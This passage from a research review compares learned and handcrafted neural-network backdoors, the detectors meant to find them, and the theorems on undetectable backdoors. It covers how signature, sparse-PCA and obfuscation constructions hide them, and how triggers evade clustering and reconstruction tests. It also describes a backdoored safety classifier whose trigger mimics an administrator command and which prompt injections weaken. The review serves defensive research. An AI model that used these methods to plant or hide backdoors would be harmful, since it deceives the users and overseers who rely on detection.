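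Poisoned examples do not always separate from clean ones in a network's internal representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed the separation for a wide range of existing attacks and offered two explanations. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms everything else in the image, or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with the image's content. The researchers then designed poisoned data that counteracted both effects. The backdoors still worked well, but defences that look for clusters performed poorly. The attackers had no control over the training, so ordinary gradient descent had produced backdoors without the usual separation.

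*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave an earlier sign of this when it applied the test of Tran and colleagues to a target class with 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test was set to flag 135 images, but for most class pairs in the experiment it found none of the poisoned ones. The hidden-trigger attack also appears in the table of unintended triggers above, where one of the new patches worked on 99.8% of images, so a learned backdoor can lack one side effect and still have another.

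### Where the network makes mistakes

If a backdoor makes a network assign a large region of possible inputs to the target class, images altered to cause any mistake might often fall in that region. Hong and colleagues tested this on SVHN and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they started with 20 clean networks, poisoned ten and handcrafted backdoors into the other ten. They then altered all the test images to cause errors, without choosing which class the network should predict. The poisoned networks misclassified a disproportionate share of the altered images as the target class, but the handcrafted ones did not.

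Abad and colleagues found the opposite for poisoned networks in their study of alternative triggers. When they used a similar method on ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, the target class was among the least common misclassifications. For WaNet, only about 1% of the altered images were classified as the target. They explain that such a search stops at the nearest class boundary, and the backdoor's region is usually further away.

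The dataset and target class can't explain the disagreement, because they were the same in both studies. But Hong and colleagues used a plain convolutional network, while Abad and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on a much larger image collection. Whatever the reason, poisoning does not always bias errors towards the target class, so a defender who finds no bias cannot conclude that a network is free of learned backdoors.

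Bowers and colleagues looked for a related side effect in their safety classifiers, which flag dangerous biological questions. They tested whether the backdoor also made the classifiers worse at catching dangerous questions that didn't contain the secret phrase.

On ordinary dangerous questions, there was no clear difference between the classifiers with backdoors and the clean ones. But when a question came inside a prompt injection, a text written to persuade the classifier not to flag the question, the classifiers with backdoors missed more than the clean ones. The backdoor also affected inputs that resembled its trigger, which was written to look like an administrator's command.

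The loss of robustness often disappeared when the training data changed:

- Near-misses of the secret phrase, labelled correctly, often brought robustness back to the level of a clean classifier.
- Prompt injections in 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless training examples often had the same effect. About 32 poisoned examples were still enough.

A developer might well include prompt injections in the training data anyway, which would accidentally remove the warning sign. In one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, 128 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked on all 100 test questions and reduced robustness slightly at most. The data for this classifier also contained near-misses of the trigger phrase. Bowers and colleagues trained only one internal classifier for each amount of poison, and they used fixed sets of test questions, which might miss a weakness that human testers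 could find by adjusting their attacks. An unrelated trigger, such as a nonsense phrase, might weaken the classifier in some other way.

### How sharply the loss curves

Hong and colleagues also compared the curvature of the loss. With only one parameter, the curvature is the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction in which the loss bends upwards most sharply. Near a minimum, moving the parameters a small distance d in this direction raises the loss by about

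λd² / 2

For d = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.165 if λ is 33, but by only 0.005 if λ is 1.

Training typically ends at a point where λ is large for the training data. If those data included triggered images, λ should be large for triggered images too. The proposed test computes λ for clean images and for the same images with the trigger added. If both values are large and similar, the network probably learned a backdoor.

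The table shows the average values for fully connected networks, with standard deviations for the triggered images. Each average comes from 100 calculations on 128 randomly chosen images. The ratio is the learned backdoor's triggered value divided by the handcrafted one's. The last column gives the same ratio after fine-tuning, calculated from the study's averages.

| Images, trigger | Learned: clean / triggered | Handcrafted: clean / triggered | Ratio | Ratio after fine-tuning |
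|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 2.42 / 0.77 ± 1.27 | 2.60 / 0.01 ± 0.04 | 77 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.81 / 2.87 ± 0.92 | 1.27 / 0.75 ± 0.96 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| SVHN, square | 30.86 / 15.31 ± 9.35 | 33.87 / 17.91 ± 49.57 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| SVHN, checkerboard | 32.80 / 33.03 ± 16.16 | 34.06 / 10.58 ± 27.83 | 3.12 | 2.7 |
| SVHN, random | 35.70 / 10.40 ± 15.93 | 33.81 / 1.21 ± 17.82 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

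The loss curved more sharply for the learned backdoor in four of the five cases, as Hong and colleagues expected. They suspect the exception arose because some training images already resembled the square trigger.

The ratios are less convincing than they look. The ratio of 77 depends on a value that the study rounds to 0.01. The exact value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which would put the ratio between about 50 and about 150. The standard deviations are also very large. For the handcrafted backdoor with the random trigger, the average over 100 calculations is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 17.82. This is possible only if some of the values were negative, so upward and downward curvature must have partly cancelled out in the average.

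The ratio also compares two networks, but a defender has only one and has to compare its clean and triggered values. These values are nearly equal for the learned checkerboard backdoors, but for the other three learned backdoors the triggered value is 29–50% of the clean one. For the handcrafted backdoors, the triggered value ranges from less than 1% to 59% of the clean one. A threshold low enough to flag all five learned backdoors would also flag three of the five handcrafted ones.

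High confidence may also explain low curvature more simply than the absence of training does. In a two-class classifier, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. It is 0.25 for p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 for p = 0.99. A very confident network therefore tends to have low curvature, and an editor can make the backdoor's predictions as confident as they like by increasing a weight.

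Finally, the test requires the trigger, and a defender who has it can already check for the backdoor by adding the trigger to some images and seeing what the network predicts. The curvature may help explain how the two kinds of backdoor differ, but it does not help find them.

### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the idea that training makes a backdoor distinguishable from the other features a network learns. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures with an added hat as cats. Because the poisoned pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labeled, it is hard to say why a detector should flag them.

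Some triggers need no attacker at all. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They list the assumptions that existing defences make:

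- Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size.
- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.
- The useful natural features occur in more examples than the attacker can poison.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, an attacker can violate the first three assumptions. The fourth seems unrealistic for real-world data, where many useful features occur in only a few examples. They assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature. An advantage of this assumption is that a backdoor needs a strong trigger to work. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

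Their argument concerns finding poisoned examples in a training set, but it also matters for finished networks. If natural features can act as triggers, a clean network can show the same side effects as a poisoned one. A detector based on these side effects will then either raise false alarms or need a threshold that lets some backdoors through.

The argument also suggests that learned backdoors could be harder to recognise than handcrafted ones in one respect. Training builds a learned backdoor from the same kind of machinery as the network's legitimate features, whereas a handcrafted backdoor may contain weights that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. DFBA's one-neuron-wide path might be an example, since DFBScanner found it in every network.

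### Unequal preparation

Researchers developed most detectors on poisoned networks, so the detectors may well work best on those. Hong and colleagues also designed their handcrafted backdoors, but not the poisoned ones, to withstand the defences they faced. They took the precautions against weight inspection, fine-tuning and pruning described earlier, and were careful to suppress unintended signs of the backdoor while strengthening the weights. They estimate that an attacker might need up to ten attempts to get past existing defences.

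This suited their aim of showing that defences assume too weak an attacker, but it means that the method of insertion and the effort to avoid detection changed together. Some of their tests also lack a poisoned network for comparison. For example, they report that a detector that needs no data failed to flag their handcrafted CIFAR-10 networks, but they don't report how it performed on poisoned ones.

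The *SoK* review by Abad and colleagues shows that the usual tests are narrow. Of the 183 papers it covers, over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the more demanding ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, and none of the top five is newer than 2021. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. The review's introduction says that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but the review's own figure for such tests is about 58%. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 new experiments, but these used just five attacks, all of which rely on poisoned data.

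Small changes in training can also make learned backdoors much harder to detect. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively a language model trained on the poisoned examples. They made 18 comparisons, using three detectors, two datasets and three kinds of trigger. Backdoors from unusually intensive training were harder to detect than those from standard training in 12 of the 18, and so were those from unusually light training. In one case, a detector that had found every standard backdoor found none of the others. It had learned from networks trained with the usual settings, and networks trained with other settings looked different.

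Yan and colleagues expected intensive training to make a model respond only to the exact trigger. In the case they examined closely, the gradient was almost flat for a long way around the trigger, so it gave a search for the trigger little guidance. This supports the idea that a backdoor becomes visible when the model also responds to similar triggers. But gradient descent produced these narrow backdoors too, so training does not always cause this broader response.

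### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The evidence so far covers different parts of the comparison:

| | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor prepared for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Tested by Hong and colleagues; DFBScanner found 97% | DFBScanner found 57–65% |
| Handcrafted | DFBScanner found 64 of 64 | Tested by Hong and colleagues |

Hong and colleagues compared the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right cell, so their results cannot separate the effect of training from that of preparation. The DFBScanner results cover three of the four cells. Preparation made a large difference in those results, and handcrafting made almost no difference. But the tests used only one detector and one handcrafted construction, and nobody has tested a handcrafted backdoor designed to evade DFBScanner.

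A better experiment would fill all four cells for several detectors, under the same conditions:

- **Backdoors.** All networks have the same architecture, trigger and target class. The researchers compare only backdoors with similar attack success rates and clean accuracy.
- **Preparation.** Both kinds of attacker know the same detectors and get the same number of attempts to avoid them.
- **Detectors.** Their designers use both learned and handcrafted backdoors to train them and set the thresholds, then test them on new networks.
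- **Clean networks.** Some receive extra training on clean data and others receive harmless edits. Otherwise a detector might only recognise that someone had changed the network, as happened with the harmless fine-tuned language model in the previous section.

If learned backdoors were still easier to find when both attackers had prepared equally well, this would be good evidence that training makes them more visible. If the difference disappeared, preparation would be the better explanation. Testing about 60 networks of each kind would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between detection rates of 90% and 70%. Handcrafting that many networks used to take a lot of skilled work, but language models can now write such edits, at least for small networks.

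The same experiment could test whether the spread makes a backdoor visible. Researchers could train some learned backdoors to respond only to the exact trigger, and handcraft others that respond to many similar patterns. If the spread is the cause, the broad handcrafted backdoors should be easy to find and the narrow learned ones should be hard to find.

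## What proofs say about detection

All the detectors described so far miss some backdoors, but it would take a proof to show that no better detector is possible. Researchers have proved that certain handcrafted backdoors escape every efficient detector, including detectors nobody has invented yet, as long as some mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. These proofs apply only under narrow conditions, which the realistic networks tested so far do not clearly meet. Other proofs show when a defender can succeed.

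### The detection game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* presents the same idea as a game:

1. A referee tosses a coin.
2. If it lands heads, the referee hands over a clean model from an agreed collection. If it lands tails, the referee hands over a model with a backdoor.
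3. The detector examines the model and guesses which kind it is.

In this game, the distinguishing advantage equals |2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1|.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the networks grow. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the network's size. The detector's design may rely on how the attack works, but not on the attacker's secret random choices. The detector has white-box access in one version of the game and black-box access in the other.

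Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on which clean models the referee can give the detector. If there is only one, and the detector has a copy, it can detect any edit by comparing the two. If the clean models come from honest runs of a particular training program, the backdoored model has to look like that program's output. If they are networks with random noise added to their weights, the attacker can hide an edit in similar noise. A theorem about one set of clean models may not hold for another.

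### Hidden from queries but visible in the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could add a backdoor and later sell applicants a service that changes a few details of their applications so that the bank approves them.

Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

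- If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer that the attacker wrote into the input.
- Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer.

Each input needs its own signature, so the trigger is not a fixed pattern. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient detector with black-box access can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original. Even someone who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help to make a new one.

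This is a much stronger obstacle to trigger reconstruction than the flat gradient in DFBA. But a defender who reads the weights may still notice the backdoor without ever producing a valid signature, because the part of the network that checks signatures sits beside the original classifier and Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it.

Fine-tuning would probably not remove this backdoor, because the defender has no triggered inputs and clean inputs usually produce no gradient in the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent does not change it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original, which is another conspicuous trace.

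Draguns and colleagues applied a related idea to language models in 2024. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that no efficient attacker can activate these backdoors without the secret, even with white-box access, but that the construction does not make them fully undetectable in the weights.

Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it works as before but reveals little about how, could hide the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues used it in 2024 to design backdoors that are undetectable even with white-box access. Their method converts a neural network into a circuit of logic gates, inserts the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. An obfuscated network may also look nothing like an ordinary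 one, so here too detectability depends on which clean models it is compared with.

### Tampering with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction is undetectable with white-box access, but only in a special kind of network. It has one hidden layer of cosines:

f(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

In learning with random Fourier features, a random number generator sets the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

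The attacker tampers only with the generator for the vectors gᵢ. The new vectors look random, but there is a secret vector s for which every product gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input as a trigger shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of full turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1 and gᵢ · s is 3.5, the trigger changes the cosine from cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81, to cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. Since every term in the sum changes sign, the network's answer does too, whatever output weights the training found, provided the original sum was not too close to zero.

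Training then runs as specified on clean data. A customer could check every training step and still receive a backdoored network, unless they also checked where the random numbers came from. One remedy is for the customer to supply the random numbers.

The clean models in this proof come from the same algorithm and data, but use truly random vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an efficient detector could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems is hard even for quantum computers, so the guarantee would no longer hold if both could be solved quickly.

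This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature-based one because its trigger s is the same for every input. Anyone who obtains an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and reuse the result.

Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which compute max(0, gᵢ · x). The attacker draws the vectors gᵢ from a distribution that varies slightly more along a secret direction v. The trigger adds a multiple of v to the input, which spreads out the values gᵢ · x. Because the units set negative values to zero, a wider spread raises their average output and can push the network over its decision threshold.

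### Sparse PCA

To detect this ReLU backdoor, a defender has to decide which of two distributions produced the vectors:

- N(0, I), in which all d coordinates are independent and have variance 1
- N(0, I + θvvᵀ), in which the variance along the direction v is 1 + θ and the variance in every perpendicular direction is still 1

The direction v has length 1 and only k nonzero entries. This is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. For d = 512 and k = ⌊√d⌋, v has 22 nonzero entries.

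Suppose θ is 2. A detector given v could measure the variance along it and find about 3 instead of 1. Without v, it could measure the variance of each coordinate separately, but the extra variance is divided among 22 of them. If it is divided equally, each of the 22 has a variance of about 1.09, which is hard to distinguish from 1 with few samples. The detector could also try every possible set of 22 coordinates, but there are about 2 × 10³⁸ of them.

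The proofs assume that no efficient method does much better than guessing if k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than

k √(log d / t)

where t is the number of samples. Here each hidden unit's vector is one sample. The assumption is a conjecture, supported by a link to another problem that researchers believe to be hard, the planted clique problem. In that problem, the task is to detect a small group of points in a random network that are all connected to each other.

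The guarantee is also asymptotic. The detector's advantage approaches zero as d grows, but the guarantee does not specify how large that advantage is at d = 512. This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures, where the advantage falls faster than one divided by any polynomial.

### From random networks to trained classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the sparse PCA argument to image classifiers that have already been trained. The attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Let w be the original weights that lead into one unit. The attack replaces them with

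w + η + ξs

where η is random noise in every direction, s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random number. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, optimised to push the network's activations along s.

The clean models in this proof have weights w + η, which contain the noise but not the secret direction. After w is subtracted and the weights are rescaled, telling the two kinds of model apart is exactly the sparse PCA problem, with θ equal to the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise in each coordinate. Under the assumption about θ, knowing the original weights doesn't help a detector.

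The researchers tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT) on three datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on a clean sample equal in size to 1% of the training data.

| Network | Images | Clean accuracy before → after the edit | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
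|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | above 99% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | above 99% |
| ConvNet | SVHN | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| ViT | SVHN | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| ConvNet | Traffic signs | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
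| ResNet-18 | Traffic signs | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| ViT | Traffic signs | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed some of these backdoors and left others intact. The theorem concerns detection, not removal, so these results don't conflict with it. The edit lowered clean accuracy by up to 9 points, but fine-tuning quickly restored much of the lost accuracy, even in networks where the backdoor survived.

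The researchers also ran three trigger-reconstruction methods on the backdoored models and on the noise-added clean ones. The mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12. Adding up the published rates gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
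| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing, even though its mean advantage is 0.14. The advantage is an absolute value, so a chance difference in either direction between ten backdoored and ten clean models makes it positive. UNICORN did somewhat better, with an advantage of 0.5 in two of the nine combinations.

These results are weak evidence of how well the backdoor is hidden. Neural Cleanse worked poorly on these networks, flagging a third of the clean models, and the trigger is not a small patch. More importantly, the theorem covers every efficient detector that reads the weights, but none of the three methods looks for unusual weights. The study did not try the row test or DFBScanner, which both examine the last layer. In the ResNet-18 and ViT networks, that layer contains the entire edit.

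### Where the tested networks leave the theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if honest training produces accurate classifiers, a backdoor that is undetectable in the game cannot noticeably reduce accuracy. Otherwise, a detector could identify the backdoored classifiers by measuring accuracy on test images.

That simple detector would work on many of the tested networks. On SVHN, the noise-added ResNet-18 networks had an average accuracy of 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The backdoored ones averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Flagging every network below 93% would catch most of the backdoored ones and hardly any of the clean ones. The detector would not help much with the ViT networks, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy.

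The likely reason is that the edit along the secret direction was too strong. In the ResNet-18 networks, θ was roughly 9,200 to 25,600, or 419 to 1,164 times k. With 22 nonzero entries (k) and ten changed sets of weights (t), the expression k √(log d / t) is about 17. The theorem requires θ to become small compared with this expression as networks grow, so it does not strictly rule out any value at a single network size, but it gives no assurance at these values.

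A defender with the original weights could detect such an edit by measuring how far each set of weights had moved from them. Noise alone moves a set by about √512 times the noise level. With θ at 9,200, the typical distance is about √(512 + 9,200) times the noise level, more than four times as far.

The researchers argue that their settings are compatible with the theorem because θ/k did not increase systematically with layer size. But they compared only three layer sizes, each from a different architecture, and the theorem requires more than a ratio that stops growing. Sparse Backdoor often worked in the experiments, and three detectors failed to find it reliably, but these results do not show that the tested networks have the undetectability the theorem describes.

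### Whether noise-added models are a fair comparison

Eggen and colleagues object that the theorem's clean models are trained networks with Gaussian noise added, which ordinary training does not produce. A detector might therefore be unable to distinguish the backdoored model from a noise-added one but still distinguish both from the networks people normally publish.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* defends its choice by defining a clean model by its behaviour. Under this definition, a network that gives the same answers as a clean one is also clean, however odd its weights look. The researchers show that, under certain conditions, the noise hardly ever changes an answer. In their tests, the noise-added networks agreed with the originals on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. Any detector that flags the backdoored models must therefore also flag noise-added models that have no backdoor.

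The theorem is a good argument against a detector that has to be right about every possible network. None of the detectors in use meets that standard, and a platform that hosts models may not need one that does. It could flag every network whose weights seem to contain added noise and ask the uploader to explain. The only false alarms would be for honest people who add such noise, and there may be few of them. The theorem would become much more relevant if attackers and many honest developers both began adding noise.

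The study also claims that any advantage a detector has against the noise-added models carries over to the original ones. This is reasonable for a detector that uses only a network's outputs, which are nearly the same in both models, but it doesn't follow for a detector that inspects the weights, because those differ.

### A backdoor along a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by using structure that training has produced. A network that distinguishes ships from trucks must have a direction in its activations that separates the two. The attackers find this direction, keep only its largest entries, and change the last layer to strengthen the network's response along it. They then optimise a pattern that pushes images of ships in the direction of trucks.

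They conjecture that, for some strengths of the edit, no practical test can recognise it from the weights of a single network. The sparse PCA proof does not apply, because the direction is not random and a defender could estimate it. They argue instead that trained weights already contain many strong directions, so another one looks natural. They also assume that the customer has no clean model to compare against and cannot train one. They don't know which strengths would be safe for the attacker, and they acknowledge that they have no proof.

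Their tests covered 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, using ResNet18 and ViT on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. The attack success rate was between 85% and 100%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 9 points in the ResNet18 networks and up to 3 in the ViT networks. After pruning, the success rate was between 44% and 100%. Neural Cleanse did not reliably identify the target class in any combination, but it normally looks for a pattern that works on images of every class, and this trigger was made for only one.

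The same triggers often worked without the backdoor. Averaged over the 16 combinations, they succeeded on 53% of images in clean networks and 93% in edited ones. For one combination the rates were 96% and 100%, so the edit made almost no difference. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' point that natural features can act as triggers. It also makes detection harder to define, because the clean network already has much of the behaviour that a detector is meant to flag.

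### When a defender can win

A defender who cannot recognise a backdoored model may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem with a different game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from a known class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
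3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which.

A defence can work only if the trigger is random. If the attackers could choose it, they could make the clean and backdoored cases look alike.

The result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of points to which the functions can assign every possible combination of the labels 0 and 1. For example, functions that each output 1 inside one interval on a line and 0 outside it can label two points in all four ways. They cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in order, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

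Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender loses with a probability roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% that guessing would give. Their defender relearns the function from its outputs. Suppose the functions are intervals and ε is 0.001. The defender evaluates the suspect function on 200 random inputs, learns an interval from the outputs, and uses it to predict the label of the input being checked. The probability that the backdoor changed the output on any of the 200 inputs is at most 20%. The defender repeats the procedure many times with new random inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. With enough votes, this defender wins at least 97% of the time.

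It works because a function with such a rare exception is unusual for its class, and relearning tends to produce a more typical one. The result does not depend on how the attacker made f*, so it covers both learned and handcrafted backdoors.

This guarantee is hard to apply to modern neural networks, however. Their VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor changes the network's output on a tiny share of ordinary inputs. It also requires the trigger to be a random ordinary input, whereas real attackers usually choose an unusual pattern.

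The defender's computing power also matters, because the general method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class. The reverse is not always true, and in some classes defence is easier than learning.

The defence is very fast for decision trees, for example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf with the answer. If a backdoor changes very few inputs, the trigger must reach a leaf after many tests, either in the original tree or in the backdoored one. Random inputs rarely do that. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of uniformly random inputs reach a leaf after 20 or more tests. The defender can therefore run the tree once, without any relearning, and raise an alarm if the input goes through unusually many tests.

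Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists in this game for sufficiently complex functions, namely circuits of logic gates whose size is polynomial in the input length. The proof assumes that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input, then obfuscates the circuit to hide the change. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all neural networks either, but one might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

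### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender with only black-box access to a model can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

The principle is easiest to see when the correct answer is the parity of certain input bits, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are 1. For any two inputs x and r, this function satisfies

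f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

where the bits are added modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. To evaluate a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and adds the two answers. Each query is a uniformly random input by itself, so the attacker's trigger no longer reaches the model except by chance. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the corrected answer is wrong with a probability of at most 2%. A majority vote over several choices of r makes errors rarer still.

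This correction works because of a property of the true labels, which the attacker does not control. Christiano and colleagues report that the 2024 study covers functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For a third group, functions whose main patterns can be identified by Fourier analysis, the defender can even produce a complete clean model. Recognising a cat in a photograph is not known to have such a structure, and adding a random image to the photograph would usually destroy it.

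In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defense against backdoors for tasks in which similar inputs should have similar answers. The defender adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, it can hardly change the average. More noise also makes ordinary answers less accurate, so the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is to choose how much noise to add. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

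### Which backdoors the theorems cover

The hardness proofs all concern structure that an attacker places in a network by inserting a signature check, obfuscating a circuit, or drawing weights from a distribution with a secret direction. The sparse PCA proof relies on the attacker controlling exactly how random that direction is. Someone who only poisons training data has no such control, because gradient descent determines how the weights change. These proofs therefore do not show that any learned backdoor is undetectable.

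Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably fail to produce an undetectable backdoor, because tests like that of Tran and colleagues had been successful, but they did not prove this. Qi and colleagues designed poisoned data that can get past such tests, but that is still far from being undetectable to every efficient method.

Theorems that help defenders against poisoned training data include the separation condition of Tran and colleagues and a 2022 result by Hanneke and colleagues, whose voting method Christiano and colleagues adapted. Neither result shows how visible a learned backdoor is in the weights of a finished network.

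The hardness proofs do not cover handcrafted backdoors in general. DFBScanner, for example, detected backdoors made with DFBA. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Hong and colleagues' claim to leave no artefacts is based on evading existing defences, but they think some of Hong and colleagues' edits might turn out to be formally undetectable.

To prove a theorem comparing either kind of backdoor with naturally trained networks, we would need a mathematical description of the weights that training normally produces. Eggen and colleagues name the lack of one as the main obstacle to proving their conjecture, and the problem is still open.
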